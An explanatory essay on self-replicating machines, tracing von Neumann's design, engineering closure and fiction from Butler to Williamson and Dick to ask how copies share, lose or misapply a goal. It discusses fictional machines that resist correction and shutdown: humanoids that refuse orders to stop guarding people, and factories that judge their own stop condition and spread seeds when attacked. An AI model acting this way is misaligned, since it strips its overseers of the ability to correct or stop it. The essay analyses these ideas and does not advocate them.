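# Self-replicating autonomous machines pursuing a shared goal in fiction and philosophy

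## What is a self-replicating machine, and when do its copies share a goal?

A self-replicating machine builds working copies of itself. It is usually pictured as a factory that builds factories, though nobody has built one. Robert Freitas (1981) presented a design for one on the Moon, which would grow from a 100-ton "seed". A NASA study group had worked through the machinery in the summer of 1980. Loaders would strip-mine the lunar soil, paving machines would use large mirrors to melt it into a hard floor, a casting robot would pour most of the parts from molten rock or metal, and a canopy of solar cells would supply the power. Transports with manipulator arms would then assemble a second factory from the parts the first had made.

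A self-replicating machine, or replicator, makes working copies of itself from what its surroundings supply. The term covers programs as well as hardware. Novelists, mathematicians, philosophers and engineers have described replicators since the nineteenth century, often as populations working on the same task. A replicator and all its descendants form a lineage. A workshop of many different machines also counts as one replicator if the machines can together build every machine in the workshop, an idea that goes back to the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler.

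### Von Neumann's design

There is a serious argument that no machine could copy itself. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. More generally, a machine that makes another must contain a full plan of its product and the means to carry it out, so each generation should be simpler than the last. Self-copying seems even harder, because a machine that contained a complete plan of itself would have to contain a plan of that plan, and so on without end.

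The mathematician John von Neumann answered both objections in a talk of 1948, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He imagined a reservoir in which about a dozen kinds of elementary part float in large numbers. Into it he put a machine with these components:

- A, a constructor, which builds any machine from the floating parts when it has a description of that machine.
- B, a copier, which makes a duplicate of any description.
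- C, a controller, which sets A and B to work in turn.
- A description, which is itself a chain of parts and works like a marked tape.

Now supply the machine with a description of A, B and C together. The controller has the constructor build a new A, B and C. It then has the copier duplicate the description, inserts the duplicate into the new machine, and cuts that machine loose. The offspring has everything the parent had, including a description, and can begin again. (In lectures the following year von Neumann had the copying come before the building. Nothing turns on the order.)

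The description covers only A, B and C. It does not have to describe itself, so there is no endless regress. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it, as it would any other chain of parts. Pesavento, in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, describes a computer version, published in 1995, that uses its description in the same two ways. The body of that machine filled 6,329 cells of a grid, and the tape holding its description filled 145,315, more than twenty times as many.

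Von Neumann held that offspring must be simpler than their parents only below a certain level of complication. Above that level, a machine can build its equal or something more complicated, because a copier of fixed size can duplicate a description of any length.

A machine might also copy itself with no description at all, by inspecting its own parts and matching them one by one. Taylor, in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability*, sets out why von Neumann preferred the tape. Probing a working machine disturbs it, whereas a tape lies still while the copier goes over it, and a line of symbols is far easier to copy than a body in three dimensions. The tape also makes heritable change possible. Write φ(X) for the description of a machine X, and add to the machine some further device F that does a job unconnected with copying. One round of replication, with the arrow standing for "builds", is

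A + B + C + F + φ(A + B + C + F) → A + B + C + F + φ(A + B + C + F)

Suppose that one symbol on the tape changes at random. If it belongs to the description of A, B or C, the offspring will as a rule be sterile. If it belongs to the description of F, the offspring has a different device, F′, and copies itself as well as its parent did:

A + B + C + F + φ(A + B + C + F′) → A + B + C + F′ + φ(A + B + C + F′)

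Every later generation then has F′ too. A broken F in the parent's body is not passed on, because the constructor builds each copy only from the tape.

Von Neumann wanted this result. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* emphasises that he knew his scheme was not the simplest way to achieve copying alone (a growing crystal copies itself in a loose sense) and that he was looking for what evolution requires. But the same feature is a weakness for anyone who wants a lineage to keep to one task, because F performs the task and is the one part of the machine that can change without interrupting the copying.

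### Kinds of replicator, and what they depend on

*Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020), a history of the idea, sorts these machines by what people hope to get from them. Standard replicators copy themselves faithfully. Evolvable replicators also pass on changes, so selection (the spread of variants that leave more working copies) can change the lineage over time. Maker replicators make other goods as well as copies of themselves, and Taylor and Dorin compare them to glorified 3D printers.

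People who work on maker replicators mostly regard evolution as a danger and look for safeguards against it, while for people who work on evolvable replicators, evolution is the purpose. Von Neumann's automaton is both kinds, since it can manufacture almost anything and its descendants can change. This overlap seems significant because people would most naturally build a maker replicator for a common task, and one that follows von Neumann's plan will also be evolvable unless its designers prevent it.

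Every replicator depends on its surroundings to make copies. *Self-Reproducing Machines*, the opening chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, states that "No system is truly self-reproducing", since copies come from a suitable structure in suitable surroundings. Von Neumann's automaton needs a reservoir of ready-made parts, and he set aside the question of fuel. DNA replicates only with the help of enzymes, as *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes. Sometimes the surroundings also supply the interpreter, which turns instructions into action. In Tierra, a computer world in which short programs copy themselves, each program contains its own copier, but Taylor points out that the machinery that reads and runs the program belongs to the operating system around it. A machine can be very simple if its surroundings do most of the work, but it will then replicate in few places. One that does more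 for itself can spread more widely but is much harder to build.

Engineers discuss this dependence in terms of closure. Freitas and Merkle's basic question in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) is whether a factory's output includes everything it consists of and needs. *The Next Evolution*, the closing chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, separates two conditions. A machine has production closure if it can make all its own components, and material closure if it can gather all its raw materials from the place where it works. The NASA design had trouble with both. Its designers thought shipping the microchips from Earth, like vitamins, might be practical, and the process for extracting aluminium needed chlorine, which is very rare in lunar soil. In 2020, Taylor and Dorin called full material closure in a physical maker replicator "a distant dream". Closure is easier for programs,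 because computers already supply memory, power and an interpreter. An AI model, for example, replicates when a computer copies its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and runs the copy.

As long as supplies last, 40 doublings turn one machine into about a trillion (2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹²), in a time that depends on how fast each machine copies itself. The engineer Eric Drexler imagined a microscopic replicator that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. In a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reproduces, he calculated that one replicator working alone would build 36 copies in ten hours. If the copies also make copies, the population doubles 36 times in those ten hours, to about 69 billion machines, and passes a trillion a little over an hour later.

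### Replication as a means and as an end

According to Taylor and Dorin, von Neumann saw self-reproduction as a means to an end. He wanted automata that could solve hard scientific and engineering problems, and he thought a line of machines that grew more complex with each generation might produce them. The lunar factory copies itself for a simpler reason, which is that ten factories smelt more metal than one. Once another factory would add nothing useful, a machine with the right instructions would stop copying itself and continue smelting.

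A replicator whose final goal is to copy itself continues until it runs out of parts, energy or room. A lineage that copies only in order to smelt could also spend its early generations doing nothing but copying, so the two may look alike for a long time.

One can also turn into the other. *The Next Evolution* describes how natural selection among evolvable replicators favours whatever helps them survive and reproduce, until survival and reproduction explain everything about how they are built and behave, and any other goals serve those two. This can happen without anyone intending it. Saying that a machine has a goal doesn't imply that it feels or wishes anything. In a simple replicator, the goal may be no more than the job its makers wrote onto the tape, while in a more capable one it is the outcome the machine plans and steers towards.

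### Four ways to share a goal

A lineage shares a goal when all its members act on the same aim. This can happen in at least four ways, and each can fail in a different way.

One way for copies to share a goal is to take orders from a common controller. *Self-Reproducing Machines* describes maker replicators that people would direct from a distance, ordering different products at different times. Whoever runs the controller, including anyone who seizes it, can change the goal of the entire lineage at once. If the link fails, the machines are left without a goal.

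A copied instruction removes the need for the link. The goal is written on the tape, as F is in von Neumann's design, and each new machine gets its own copy. This suits a lineage that is too large or too far away for anyone to direct. But the makers then have no single place to correct a mistake. A fault in the original instruction appears in every machine, and a later fault passes to all descendants of the machine where it arose.

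Separate instructions may also happen to agree. Suppose two companies that know nothing of each other release replicators to collect plastic from the same sea. The two populations share no ancestor or controller, yet they work towards the same result. Their cooperation lasts only as long as their instructions agree. If one company wants the plastic recycled and the other wants it burned, the machines will come into conflict over what to do with the plastic they collect.

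Finally, machines with different aims can agree on a joint plan, even if they have nothing else in common. Like trading partners, each expects to achieve more of its own aim by working with the others. Because each keeps its original aim, the machines need a reason to stick to the agreement, such as inspection, penalties or the prospect of future dealings.

Actual designs would probably mix these. A common controller, for example, works only if each machine has a receiver and acts on the signals it receives, and in a self-copying machine the tape must describe both. Central control therefore depends on copied instructions, which a copying error could remove.

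Even exact copies of a machine may not share a goal, because the goal may refer to the machine that holds it. An impersonal goal such as "a factory stands here" means the same thing in every copy, so any machine that builds the factory achieves the goal for all of them. If the goal is self-referring, such as "my factory stands here," each copy aims for a factory of its own, and two copies on a plot with room for only one factory have incompatible goals.

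Replicators need some self-reference. In a later version of von Neumann's design, laid out on a grid of cells, the description specifies the offspring's position relative to the parent, so the same description gives a new site in each generation. If it gave one fixed site, every machine in the lineage would start building on the same spot. So even a lineage with an entirely impersonal goal needs some instructions that refer to the machine holding them, and its makers have to keep those instructions separate from the goal.

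### Specification, drift and control

Anyone who sets a lineage to work has three problems, and copying makes each of them worse. One is specification, which means putting what the makers want into a form that the machine acts on. The makers of the lunar factory want useful metal, but the tape has to contain something more exact, perhaps a tonnage. A tonnage leaves out a good deal, such as which parts of the Moon to leave alone. In a single factory that omission is a nuisance that someone can correct, but after 40 doublings a trillion machines are acting on it.

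Drift is a change in what a machine or lineage pursues. It can result from copying errors, as when F becomes F′, or from selection, learning, or a new interpretation of an unchanged instruction.

Control is the makers' ability to limit, redirect or stop the machines after releasing them. It is easy to fit one factory with an off switch, but an off switch for a lineage has to work in every machine, including those nobody has seen. Its design also has to be on the tape, where it is as exposed to copying errors as everything else.

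## Who first imagined machines that reproduce, and what were the machines thought to want?

The first people to write about machines that reproduce were arguing about animals. René Descartes had taught that animals are machines. In 1683 the French writer Bernard de Fontenelle objected that a male and a female dog-machine will eventually produce a third, while two watches will never produce another watch, however long they lie side by side. Taylor and Dorin find the first long discussion of an artificial machine that copies itself in *Natural Theology* (1802), by the clergyman William Paley. He imagined a watch that contains the moulds and tools for making another watch. Paley argued that copying only passes on a design, so however many watches came before, somebody must have designed the first one to tell the time. His watches don't want anything. They serve their designer's purpose, which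 never changes because Paley imagined only exact copies.

Thirty years later the German-born inventor John Adolphus Etzler proposed to put such machines to work. Taylor (2023), in *An Afterword to Rise of the Self-Replicators*, adds him to the history because of his 1833 book, *The Paradise within the Reach of All Men*. Etzler promised that within ten years machines driven by wind, waves, tides and sunlight could do all human work. Investors would pay only for the first machines and moulds, which would make all the rest. He assumed that the number of machines would grow tenfold every year, so one machine would become a million in six years. The machines would make whatever people had supplied a mould for, so their goals were entirely those of their owners. Taylor likens the mould to von Neumann's tape, but notes that it is unclear how a machine could contain a mould of itself. A group of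 machines with different moulds might be able to do this collectively.

### Butler's machines improve without trying

Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) undercut Paley by explaining how living things could come to look designed without a designer. Samuel Butler read it while farming sheep in New Zealand, and in June 1863 he applied its theory to machinery in "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to a Christchurch newspaper.

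In the letter, reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, Butler observed that machines were improving far faster than animals or plants. He suggested that usefulness to people determines which machines survive, as natural selection does for living things. The machines don't need goals for this to happen. People copy the ones that serve them well and abandon the others, so watches, for example, might one day replace clocks.

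Butler thought machines would surpass us because engineers kept adding self-regulating devices that would serve machines as intellect serves people. These superior beings would have no ambition or envy, only "the contentment of a spirit that knows no wants". They would keep us as we keep horses and dogs, and would treat us kindly because they would need us to feed them, repair them and deliver their young. Butler proposed destroying every machine immediately. He added that if anyone called this impossible, it proved that our servitude had already begun.

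Butler expanded the argument into three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Its narrator visits a country that gave up its machines some five hundred years earlier, and translates the treatise that persuaded it to do so, "The Book of the Machines". Much of the treatise answers objections, the most obvious being that machines cannot reproduce because people have to make them. It replies that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. People are part of the machines' reproductive system in the same way that the bee is part of the clover's. The treatise also argues that machines can have a reproductive system even if no individual machine produces another of its kind. No thimble ever made a thimble, but a butterfly lays an egg rather than producing a butterfly directly, and most ants and bees never breed at all. The treatise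 describes a steam engine as a society of parts, each with its own specialised breeders.

The clover example rebuts the claim that a true replicator must do everything for itself, since every replicator depends on its surroundings. It gives less reason for alarm, because a bee doesn't know that it is pollinating clover and could not decide to stop, whereas people know that they are building engines. Butler has his author respond that anyone who refuses to use the best machines falls behind those who use them, so people go on improving machinery even if they would all be safer without it. The author writes as though the machines had planned this, remarking that "they serve that they may rule". But competition among people is enough to explain the improvements, and a steam engine with no goals would benefit from it just as much.

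These machines do not share a goal either. The treatise reports that even people who would happily accept rule by machines expect the machines to be permanently at war with one another, with human beings doing most of the fighting. One kind of engine displaces another, as species do. Machines as a whole rise to supremacy without needing to cooperate.

Another objection is that an engine has no will of its own. The author replies by questioning how much will the engine driver has, rather than by claiming that the engine has one. The driver can stop the train whenever he pleases, but he pleases to stop only where his employers have told him to or where something blocks the line. He obeys them because they provide his food and warmth, much as the engine runs because someone supplies coal. If that is all there is to the driver's will, the engine is not much worse off without one.

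A second writer in *Erewhon* argues the opposite, that machines are limbs which people happen to keep outside their bodies. A spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. On this view it makes no sense to ask what a machine wants, because its goal is whatever its user is trying to do. Butler had argued the same in an 1865 newspaper piece, "Lucubratio Ebria", where he called it a mistake to treat machines as living things and to expect their triumph. He seems to have taken both positions seriously, and according to Taylor and Dorin his commentators still disagree about whether he meant to support or criticise Darwin's theory.

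The limb theory fits a spade well, since a spade does nothing when its owner puts it down. It fits less well as machines do more unattended, and the treatise already raised the worry that steam engines, unlike ploughs, had "stomachs of their own". It would be hard to count a machine as a limb if it gathered its own fuel and built copies of itself.

In the novel, the limb theorist loses the argument. The Erewhonians destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years, a cutoff they settle on after a long argument about whether to save a washerwoman's mangle. The civil war over the machines is said to have killed half the population, and the side that opposed machinery won with the most advanced weapons it could invent. Butler's joke has a serious point, which is that competition drives people to improve machines even when they are fighting to get rid of them.

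### Wants of their own, and no consciousness

Alfred Marshall, a young Cambridge fellow who later became a famous economist, worked out how a machine might acquire wants at about the time Butler was writing. He presented the idea in a paper called "Ye Machine", which he read to a discussion club in about 1867. As Taylor and Dorin describe it, the machine contains many wheels, and whenever two of them turn together, it links them with a loose band. Each repetition tightens the band until turning one wheel turns the other, so the machine learns which things go together. Marshall thought that if good or bad results were fed back to the machine, it would also develop instincts to keep itself in certain desired states.

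He then supposed that the machine, like Paley's watch, could make others like itself with slight variations. Those best at getting fuel would run longest, and he expected natural selection among them to produce cooperation and even sympathy and moral character. This appears to be the earliest replicator with anything like goals of its own, which come from learning and selection rather than from a designer. Marshall was optimistic about where selection would lead, but he did not demonstrate that it would lead there. The paper cannot have had much influence, because it was not published until 1994.

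George Eliot imagined machines that have every ability and no inner life. Her chapter "Shadows of the Coming Race", in *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), is a dialogue between a gloomy narrator and his friend Trost. The narrator has watched a machine at the Bank of England weigh gold coins and reject the bad ones, and he wonders whether such devices will replace us. Trost answers that machines are extensions of the human body and would cease when we did. But he has also said that better machines need less tending, and the narrator replies that they may eventually need none, and may repair and reproduce themselves. No inventor would have to intend this, since every new device has effects its inventor did not foresee. By then idleness would have ruined most human beings, and natural selection would eliminate them.

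The narrator then pictures a parliament of machines in which one member discharges a powerful current at another "entirely without animosity". He suggests that consciousness was only ever an "idle parasite" on the real work. Butler had promised the machines perpetual calm in his letter, which is still a state of mind. Eliot's machines have no states of mind, so they do everything we do without wanting any of it. She has the narrator admit that nobody really holds these ideas, so it would be wrong to read the chapter as a forecast. But it does separate two questions that are easy to confuse, whether a machine pursues something effectively and whether it feels anything while doing so.

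Butler suspected Eliot of taking the idea from *Erewhon*. Taylor and Dorin think she could easily have reached it independently, since she had read Darwin within days of publication, though she may have been alluding to Butler's novel.

### A common cause and a lost formula

The next significant treatment of machine reproduction after Eliot's that Taylor knows of is *Voyage to Faremido*, published in 1916 by the Hungarian satirist Frigyes Karinthy. In it, Gulliver visits a planet of musical machines that build their own kind in a vast factory. Six or seven machines build each new one, checking every part for faults as they go. Karinthy never explains where the machines came from, and nobody has given them a task.

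Four years later, Karel Čapek wrote about machines that revolt against their assigned work. His play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1920) introduced the word "robot" into English. The robots are artificial workers made of living tissue, without desires or feelings, and a factory produces them by the million using a secret formula. The factory's manager, Domin, tells a visitor that a working machine must not play the piano or feel happy, just as a petrol engine should have no tassels or ornaments. The designers have tried to leave out everything except the ability to follow orders.

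A scientist at the factory spoils this scheme by giving some robots pain and irritability. They come to despise their masters and revolt, and soon the people in the factory are the last humans alive. As Taylor and Dorin point out, robots already do most of the production, so they build their own kind collectively. But they lack the formula for the living material, which their makers have kept in a safe. In terms of von Neumann's later design, the robots are the constructor and the formula is the tape. The besieged humans plan to trade the formula for their lives, but then discover that the document no longer exists.

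In Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the robots are united by hatred of their masters, so victory leaves them without a cause. They kill every human except Alquist, the company's builder, whom they spare because he is a worker. The same loyalty to labour held their revolt together, but it has left them with a man who cannot reconstruct the formula for making robots, which a physicist might have done. *RUR*, an online introduction to the play, quotes their discovery that they can now manufacture anything except robots, since the machines turn out only "bloody chunks of meat".

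The robots' new common goal is that there should be more robots. The robot leader Damon offers himself for dissection and, screaming on the table, orders Alquist to continue. His sacrifice makes sense only if the goal is impersonal, because a robot seeking its own survival would never volunteer. The sacrifice fails because the robots agree on the goal but lack the instructions needed to achieve it.

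Čapek saves the robots another way. Two of them, Primus and Helena, fall in love, and Alquist sends them out as a new Adam and Eve. The play doesn't explain how this could happen, and it is far from the success Damon had dreamed of for the robots, with a thousand steam-powered mothers pouring out more of them. Any children the couple had would not come from the factory, and nobody has specified what they should pursue.

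### Bernal's globes and Campbell's successors

In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the crystallographer J. D. Bernal considered self-reproducing structures as a serious possibility for the future. As Taylor and Dorin summarise his proposal, people would live in hollow globes about ten miles across, each housing twenty or thirty thousand people and built largely from asteroid material. Bernal thought a globe's main activity should be to grow and reproduce, because one that only kept its inhabitants alive would be little more than a small Earth. A globe might build a new one inside itself and then break open, or, more probably, build one alongside and stay in contact until the new globe could manage alone.

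The human colonists supply the globes' purposes, but nobody plans the largest step, which is leaving the solar system. As the globes multiply, they compete for sunlight and meteoric matter, and sooner or later the pressure drives an adventurous colony out. Bernal also expected the globes to diverge according to their construction and the "tendencies of their colonists", so a common origin would not guarantee a common aim. He was more cautious about artificial life, which he thought people would use as a servant and let evolve freely only in experiments.

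Writers for American magazines had meanwhile begun to imagine machines that design other machines. In Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926), which Taylor added to the history, an artificial brain escapes from its inventor and builds an army of metal giants. To avoid repeating its inventor's mistake, it gives them too little intelligence to revolt. This solves the control problem only as long as the brain doesn't need more intelligent machines.

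John W. Campbell, who had studied under the mathematician Norbert Wiener, wrote "The Last Evolution" (1932). As Taylor and Dorin recount it, people and intelligent machines live together peacefully until invaders arrive from another solar system. The machines need a more intelligent machine to defeat the invaders, so they design one. It designs a better one in turn, and after several rounds the last machine drives the invaders off. By then the human race has died out, and the machine is alone on Earth.

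Each machine in this chain is a successor to its builder rather than a copy, and the only thing that demonstrably passes down the line is the task of repelling the attack. The final machine fully accomplishes that task, but if the purpose was to save the people, it fails completely. Campbell doesn't treat this as a failure. His last two humans comfort themselves with the thought that the machines are the children of men and will continue to evolve. Readers who accept that will find the ending hopeful, but they have to care more about the lineage than about the people who started it.

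In Campbell's story "The Machine" (1935), a human-like race builds a thinking machine and instructs it to make better versions of itself, according to Taylor and Dorin's *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*. The resulting machine looks after all the race's basic needs, and its makers gradually lose their intelligence and their ability to fend for themselves. They start to treat the machine as a god. It concludes that its presence harms them and leaves the planet so that they can learn to live without it. This benign ending depends on what "better" turned out to mean, since a machine could have become better at serving its makers and stayed until they were helpless.

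By the early 1940s, writers were giving replicators specific jobs. In "The Mechanical Mice" (1941), a "Robot Mother" has small workers that fetch the raw materials she needs to reproduce. In A. E. van Vogt's "M 33 in Andromeda" (1943), human explorers defeat an intelligence the size of a galaxy by building a self-reproducing machine that manufactures torpedoes. This replicator is built to serve its makers' purpose, unlike Butler's engines, which improve through a competition that nobody directs.

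The change was uneven. Etzler had assigned tasks to his machines a century earlier, and S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" (1929) still presented machines replacing humanity as simply the next stage of evolution. The writers who did give their machines a task did not explain how a parent machine would pass it to its copies. Von Neumann supplied that step in 1948 by putting the task on the tape.

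## What goes wrong when self-replicating machines do exactly what they were told?

Putting the task on the tape gives every copy the same task as its parent, but that task may still be the wrong one. In several well-known stories, the servants always obey an instruction that never changes, and the trouble comes from what it leaves out.

### The broom and the bottle factory

In Goethe's 1797 poem *Der Zauberlehrling* ("The Sorcerer's Apprentice"), a boy has memorised some of his master's magic words. While the sorcerer is out, he uses them to give an old broom two legs and a head and send it to the river to fetch water for a bath. Soon the bath and every basin are full. The boy orders the broom to stand still, but he has forgotten the word that turns it back into a broom. He calls it spiteful and a creature from hell, then splits it with a hatchet. Both halves stand up as "a pair of servants"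 and run to the river. The sorcerer comes home and sends both into the corner with one command.

In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice," the apprentice makes the second broom by splitting the first with a hatchet, so the broom is not a self-replicator. But the second broom has the same task as the first, so the house floods faster. The apprentice sees malice in a servant that is only doing its job. His order named an action and a destination but not an amount, and he had learned how to start the work but not how to stop it. The sorcerer could presumably give the same vague order safely, because he would watch the bath and say the word to stop the broom when it was full.

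Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), took up the fable in a lecture at the end of 1959. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) answered people who thought Samuel Butler's fears were absurd because a machine can only produce what people put into it. He pointed to draughts-playing programs that could beat their programmer after ten to twenty hours of play. The programmer had given the machine a way to learn, but could not foresee everything it would learn.

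Wiener worried mainly that people would not stop a machine in time. They need both the power to stop it and the information that they should. He compared people who have only the power to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. The owner of an automatic bottle factory set to maximum productivity can switch it off at any time, but he may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if a machine acts too fast for people to step in, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire".

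His version of the fable has only one broom, and his factory doesn't copy itself. If the factory copied itself once a month, and the copies did the same, an owner who noticed the problem six months late would have 64 bottle factories to close instead of one.

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener returned to the broom and drew the more general lesson that magic gives people exactly what they ask for, whatever they meant. One of his examples is W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish on a talisman for £200 without making their son's survival a condition, and receive the money as compensation after he is killed at work. Wiener expected learning machines to follow instructions just as literally. A machine set to win a war game would win by the rules even if this exterminated its own side, unless the definition of victory required survival.

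More careful wording is not enough, because nobody making a wish could list everything they would hate to lose. Wiener pointed out that people don't normally have to, because they can check their progress and turn back if they dislike where it is leading. If nobody can inspect a machine until it has finished, its designers have to foresee everything at the start. He thought failsafe devices help only against dangers that somebody has already recognised.

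The same book describes how a machine might reproduce by a different method from von Neumann's. Wiener imagined feeding the same random electrical noise into an unknown circuit and a bank of standard circuits. Multiplying the outputs together and averaging the products over time shows how much of each standard circuit is needed to imitate the unknown one. The apparatus can use those figures to set its own dials so that the bank behaves like the original. Nobody has to know how the original works or what it is for, so this method would copy a badly chosen purpose as readily as a good one. Wiener did not make that connection. He discussed reproduction and literal-mindedness in separate chapters, and in his retelling of the sorcerer's apprentice story, too, the broom is not split in two.

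### Obedience and protection

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, 1947), the character who wrote the robots' instruction had considered it with great care, unlike the apprentice, who gave his order without thinking. Small black robots called humanoids arrive in the town of Two Rivers, each wearing a nameplate with their Prime Directive, "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". They run their own showroom and unpack one another from crates. They tell Underhill, who sells an older make of robot, that they require no human service, so presumably they also build one another.

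The humanoids are never hostile. They ask Underhill to sign over his property in exchange for their services. When he replies that he would rather run his own business, support his family and take care of himself, one tells him that this is impossible under the Prime Directive. Another pulls him over after he drives through a red light. It doesn't want to punish him, but explains that driving is too dangerous for humans and that every car will soon have a humanoid at the wheel.

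The slogan gives neither obeying nor guarding priority. Often the two don't conflict, so when Underhill shouts at a humanoid to get out of his office, it leaves. But if he orders one to let him drive, it cannot obey him without exposing him to harm, and the humanoids settle such conflicts in favour of guarding. Since almost everything people do involves some risk, the humanoids will follow very few orders. They won't follow an order to stop guarding people, the one command that could correct the directive, because an unguarded person is more likely to get hurt.

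Underhill's household android, by contrast, is so stupid that it clears the dinner away before anybody has eaten, but it stops when he says "Stop, stop!" slowly and at the right pitch.

Ranking obedience first would have defeated the inventor's purpose, because a robot that always obeys will fight for whoever gives it orders. The inventor, Sledge, is an old man who lodges with the Underhills. Years earlier, on the planet Wing IV, he discovered a new physical force, which led to a war that destroyed his world. He then designed the humanoids to look after people and made them proof against human interference so that nobody could exploit them. That protection also stopped him from correcting his own mistake.

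One great brain on Wing IV, which the humanoids call Humanoid Central, controls and powers them all. "We are all one, really," a humanoid tells Underhill. This is the clearest case of a lineage that shares a goal through a common controller. The goal doesn't drift, and no unit can misunderstand the others. Anyone who reached the controller could correct every humanoid at once, but Sledge's precautions keep everybody out. He and Underhill build a device to attack the brain from Two Rivers, but it fails. The humanoids take Sledge away for brain surgery, and he wakes up content, believing that a tumour had made him imagine he invented them.

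The humanoids also promise to increase human happiness, but this instruction has results that Sledge didn't intend. They use surgery to make people happy, and fear of the surgery makes people say they are happy. At the end, the humanoid driving Underhill home notices that he is shuddering. In the passage, which Galaxy Press reprints, he hastily assures it that he is "perfectly happy, under the Prime Directive" and adds, "You won't have to operate on me."

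Isaac Asimov's robot stories of the same period suggest that ranking protection above obedience need not lead to this outcome. His robots also put preventing harm before following orders, and they mostly live peacefully with people. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, an essay comparing the two writers, finds a subtler threat in Williamson, whose machines endanger people by being so eager to help and protect them. The ranking is much the same, but the humanoids count any risk as harm and give no weight to what their protection takes away. A directive that applied only above some threshold of danger would leave people more freedom, but somebody would have to choose the threshold, and Humanoid Central would apply it on every inhabited planet.

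Williamson traced the story's emotional force to a childhood among adults who were trying to keep him safe. Parents, like robots, face a conflict between obeying people and protecting them. But children grow up and leave, while the humanoids follow a directive that has no provision for anyone to leave their care.

### A stop condition that the factories judge

In Philip K. Dick's "Autofac," published in *Galaxy* in November 1955, a network of underground automatic factories set up during a world war supplies the survivors with everything they need. The factories mine their own ore, make the goods and deliver them by driverless truck. People were supposed to take over again once they could look after themselves.

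The survivors believe that time has come. Srinivasan (2001) explains in *I'm Sterile—but My Robot's Not* that the Institute of Applied Cybernetics, which programmed the factories, has either been destroyed or can no longer reach them. Nobody else has the authority to declare the emergency over, so the factories go by their own assessment. They are also using up the planet's raw materials. A factory's representative acknowledges that supplies are dangerously low and concludes that the rest should go into consumer goods.

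This makes the stop condition almost impossible to meet. People could show they no longer need the factories by running their own industry, but they would need the ore that the factories are taking. An instruction to carry on until something happens is safe only if carrying on doesn't prevent it from happening. The Institute seems to have overlooked this, perhaps because it expected to be around to make the decision itself.

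The survivors first try to get the factories' attention. They wreck a delivery, and the truck radios for an identical replacement. They then pretend to be disgusted by the milk, and the truck gives them a checklist of possible complaints. The checklist covers almost anything that could be wrong with the milk, but the men object to the factories still supplying it. They finally write in a blank space that the product is "thoroughly pizzled". The word is meaningless and fits no category, so the factory sends a machine to investigate. The machine can talk but cannot handle concepts, and the men fail to persuade it that the network should shut down.

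In Wiener's terms, the survivors' feedback channel can carry only one kind of message, a complaint about quality. The factories respond to every such complaint, so they would look very responsive to anyone who counted resolved complaints.

The men then turn the factories against each other. Srinivasan notes that each factory produces for its own sector and doesn't work with the others. Two factories have run out of tungsten, so the men use a stock of it as bait, and the factories go to war over it. Their instructions are alike, but each factory's goal is in effect "my sector is supplied". Because that goal refers to the factory's own sector, the two factories come into conflict as soon as there isn't enough tungsten for both. If the goal had been "people everywhere are supplied", the factories would have had reason to share the metal, and the trick would probably have failed.

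The war seems to work. Then the men search the ruins of one factory for usable machinery and discover that its lowest level is still running and shooting out metal seeds. Each seed can grow into a miniature factory from the materials around it. One of the men wonders whether some seeds might leave the Earth and spread factories through the universe. As when the sorcerer's apprentice splits the broom with a hatchet, an attempt to stop the machines by force ends with more of them.

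Srinivasan quotes Dick's own explanation that fully automated factories might develop the instinct for survival that living things have. On that reading, the factories have acquired a new goal. But the ending also makes sense if their goal hasn't changed, because a factory ordered to keep people supplied can still carry out the order when it is about to be destroyed, by leaving other factories behind. Srinivasan takes a more hopeful view and sees the seeds as something of humanity that will outlive a sterile, irradiated population, though that would be little comfort to the people who had hoped to make their own milk.

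Dick was early with the idea. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that he had probably read von Neumann, but that his manuscript may predate the 1955 magazine article that popularized von Neumann's work.

### Why a production order leads to copying

Nothing in the story suggests that anybody told Dick's factories to multiply. A machine with a production order might copy itself in case it is destroyed, but the lunar factory's reason for copying itself applies even when nothing threatens it, because ten factories produce more than one does.

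In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proposed an "artificial living plant", a machine that would sit on the seashore, take its materials from air, water and sand, and build copies of itself. In a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reproduces, he compared it with an ordinary automatic factory. The factory would be simpler to design, but its output would stay constant, while plants that copied themselves once a year would number more than a billion after 30 years. People would harvest the plants themselves for their magnesium, as they harvest cotton, rather than have them make a separate product.

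For most products, such as metal or bottles, the time a factory spends building another factory is time it could have spent on production. When should it stop copying itself and start producing?

Suppose that the number of factories doubles in every period T and that the makers want as much metal as possible by a deadline D. The lineage starts with one factory, does nothing but copy until time s, and then does nothing but smelt. At time s there are 2^(s/T) factories, and each has D − s left in which to work. If one factory makes r tonnes a year, the total output is

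r × 2^(s/T) × (D − s)

Copying for longer increases the number of factories but leaves them less time. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero shows that the two effects balance when

D − s = T / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 T

For T = 1 year and D = 20 years, the lineage copies itself for about 18.6 years and smelts for about the last 17 months. It has about 386,000 factories when smelting starts, and together they make roughly 28,000 times as much metal as one factory would make in 20 years.

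The length of the smelting period does not depend on the deadline. With a century to work in, the lineage would still smelt only in the last 17 months. If the deadline were less than 17 months away, it would not copy at all. With no deadline and unlimited material, there is no best time to switch from copying to smelting, because another year of copying always improves the result. A lineage that kept following this reasoning would never make any metal.

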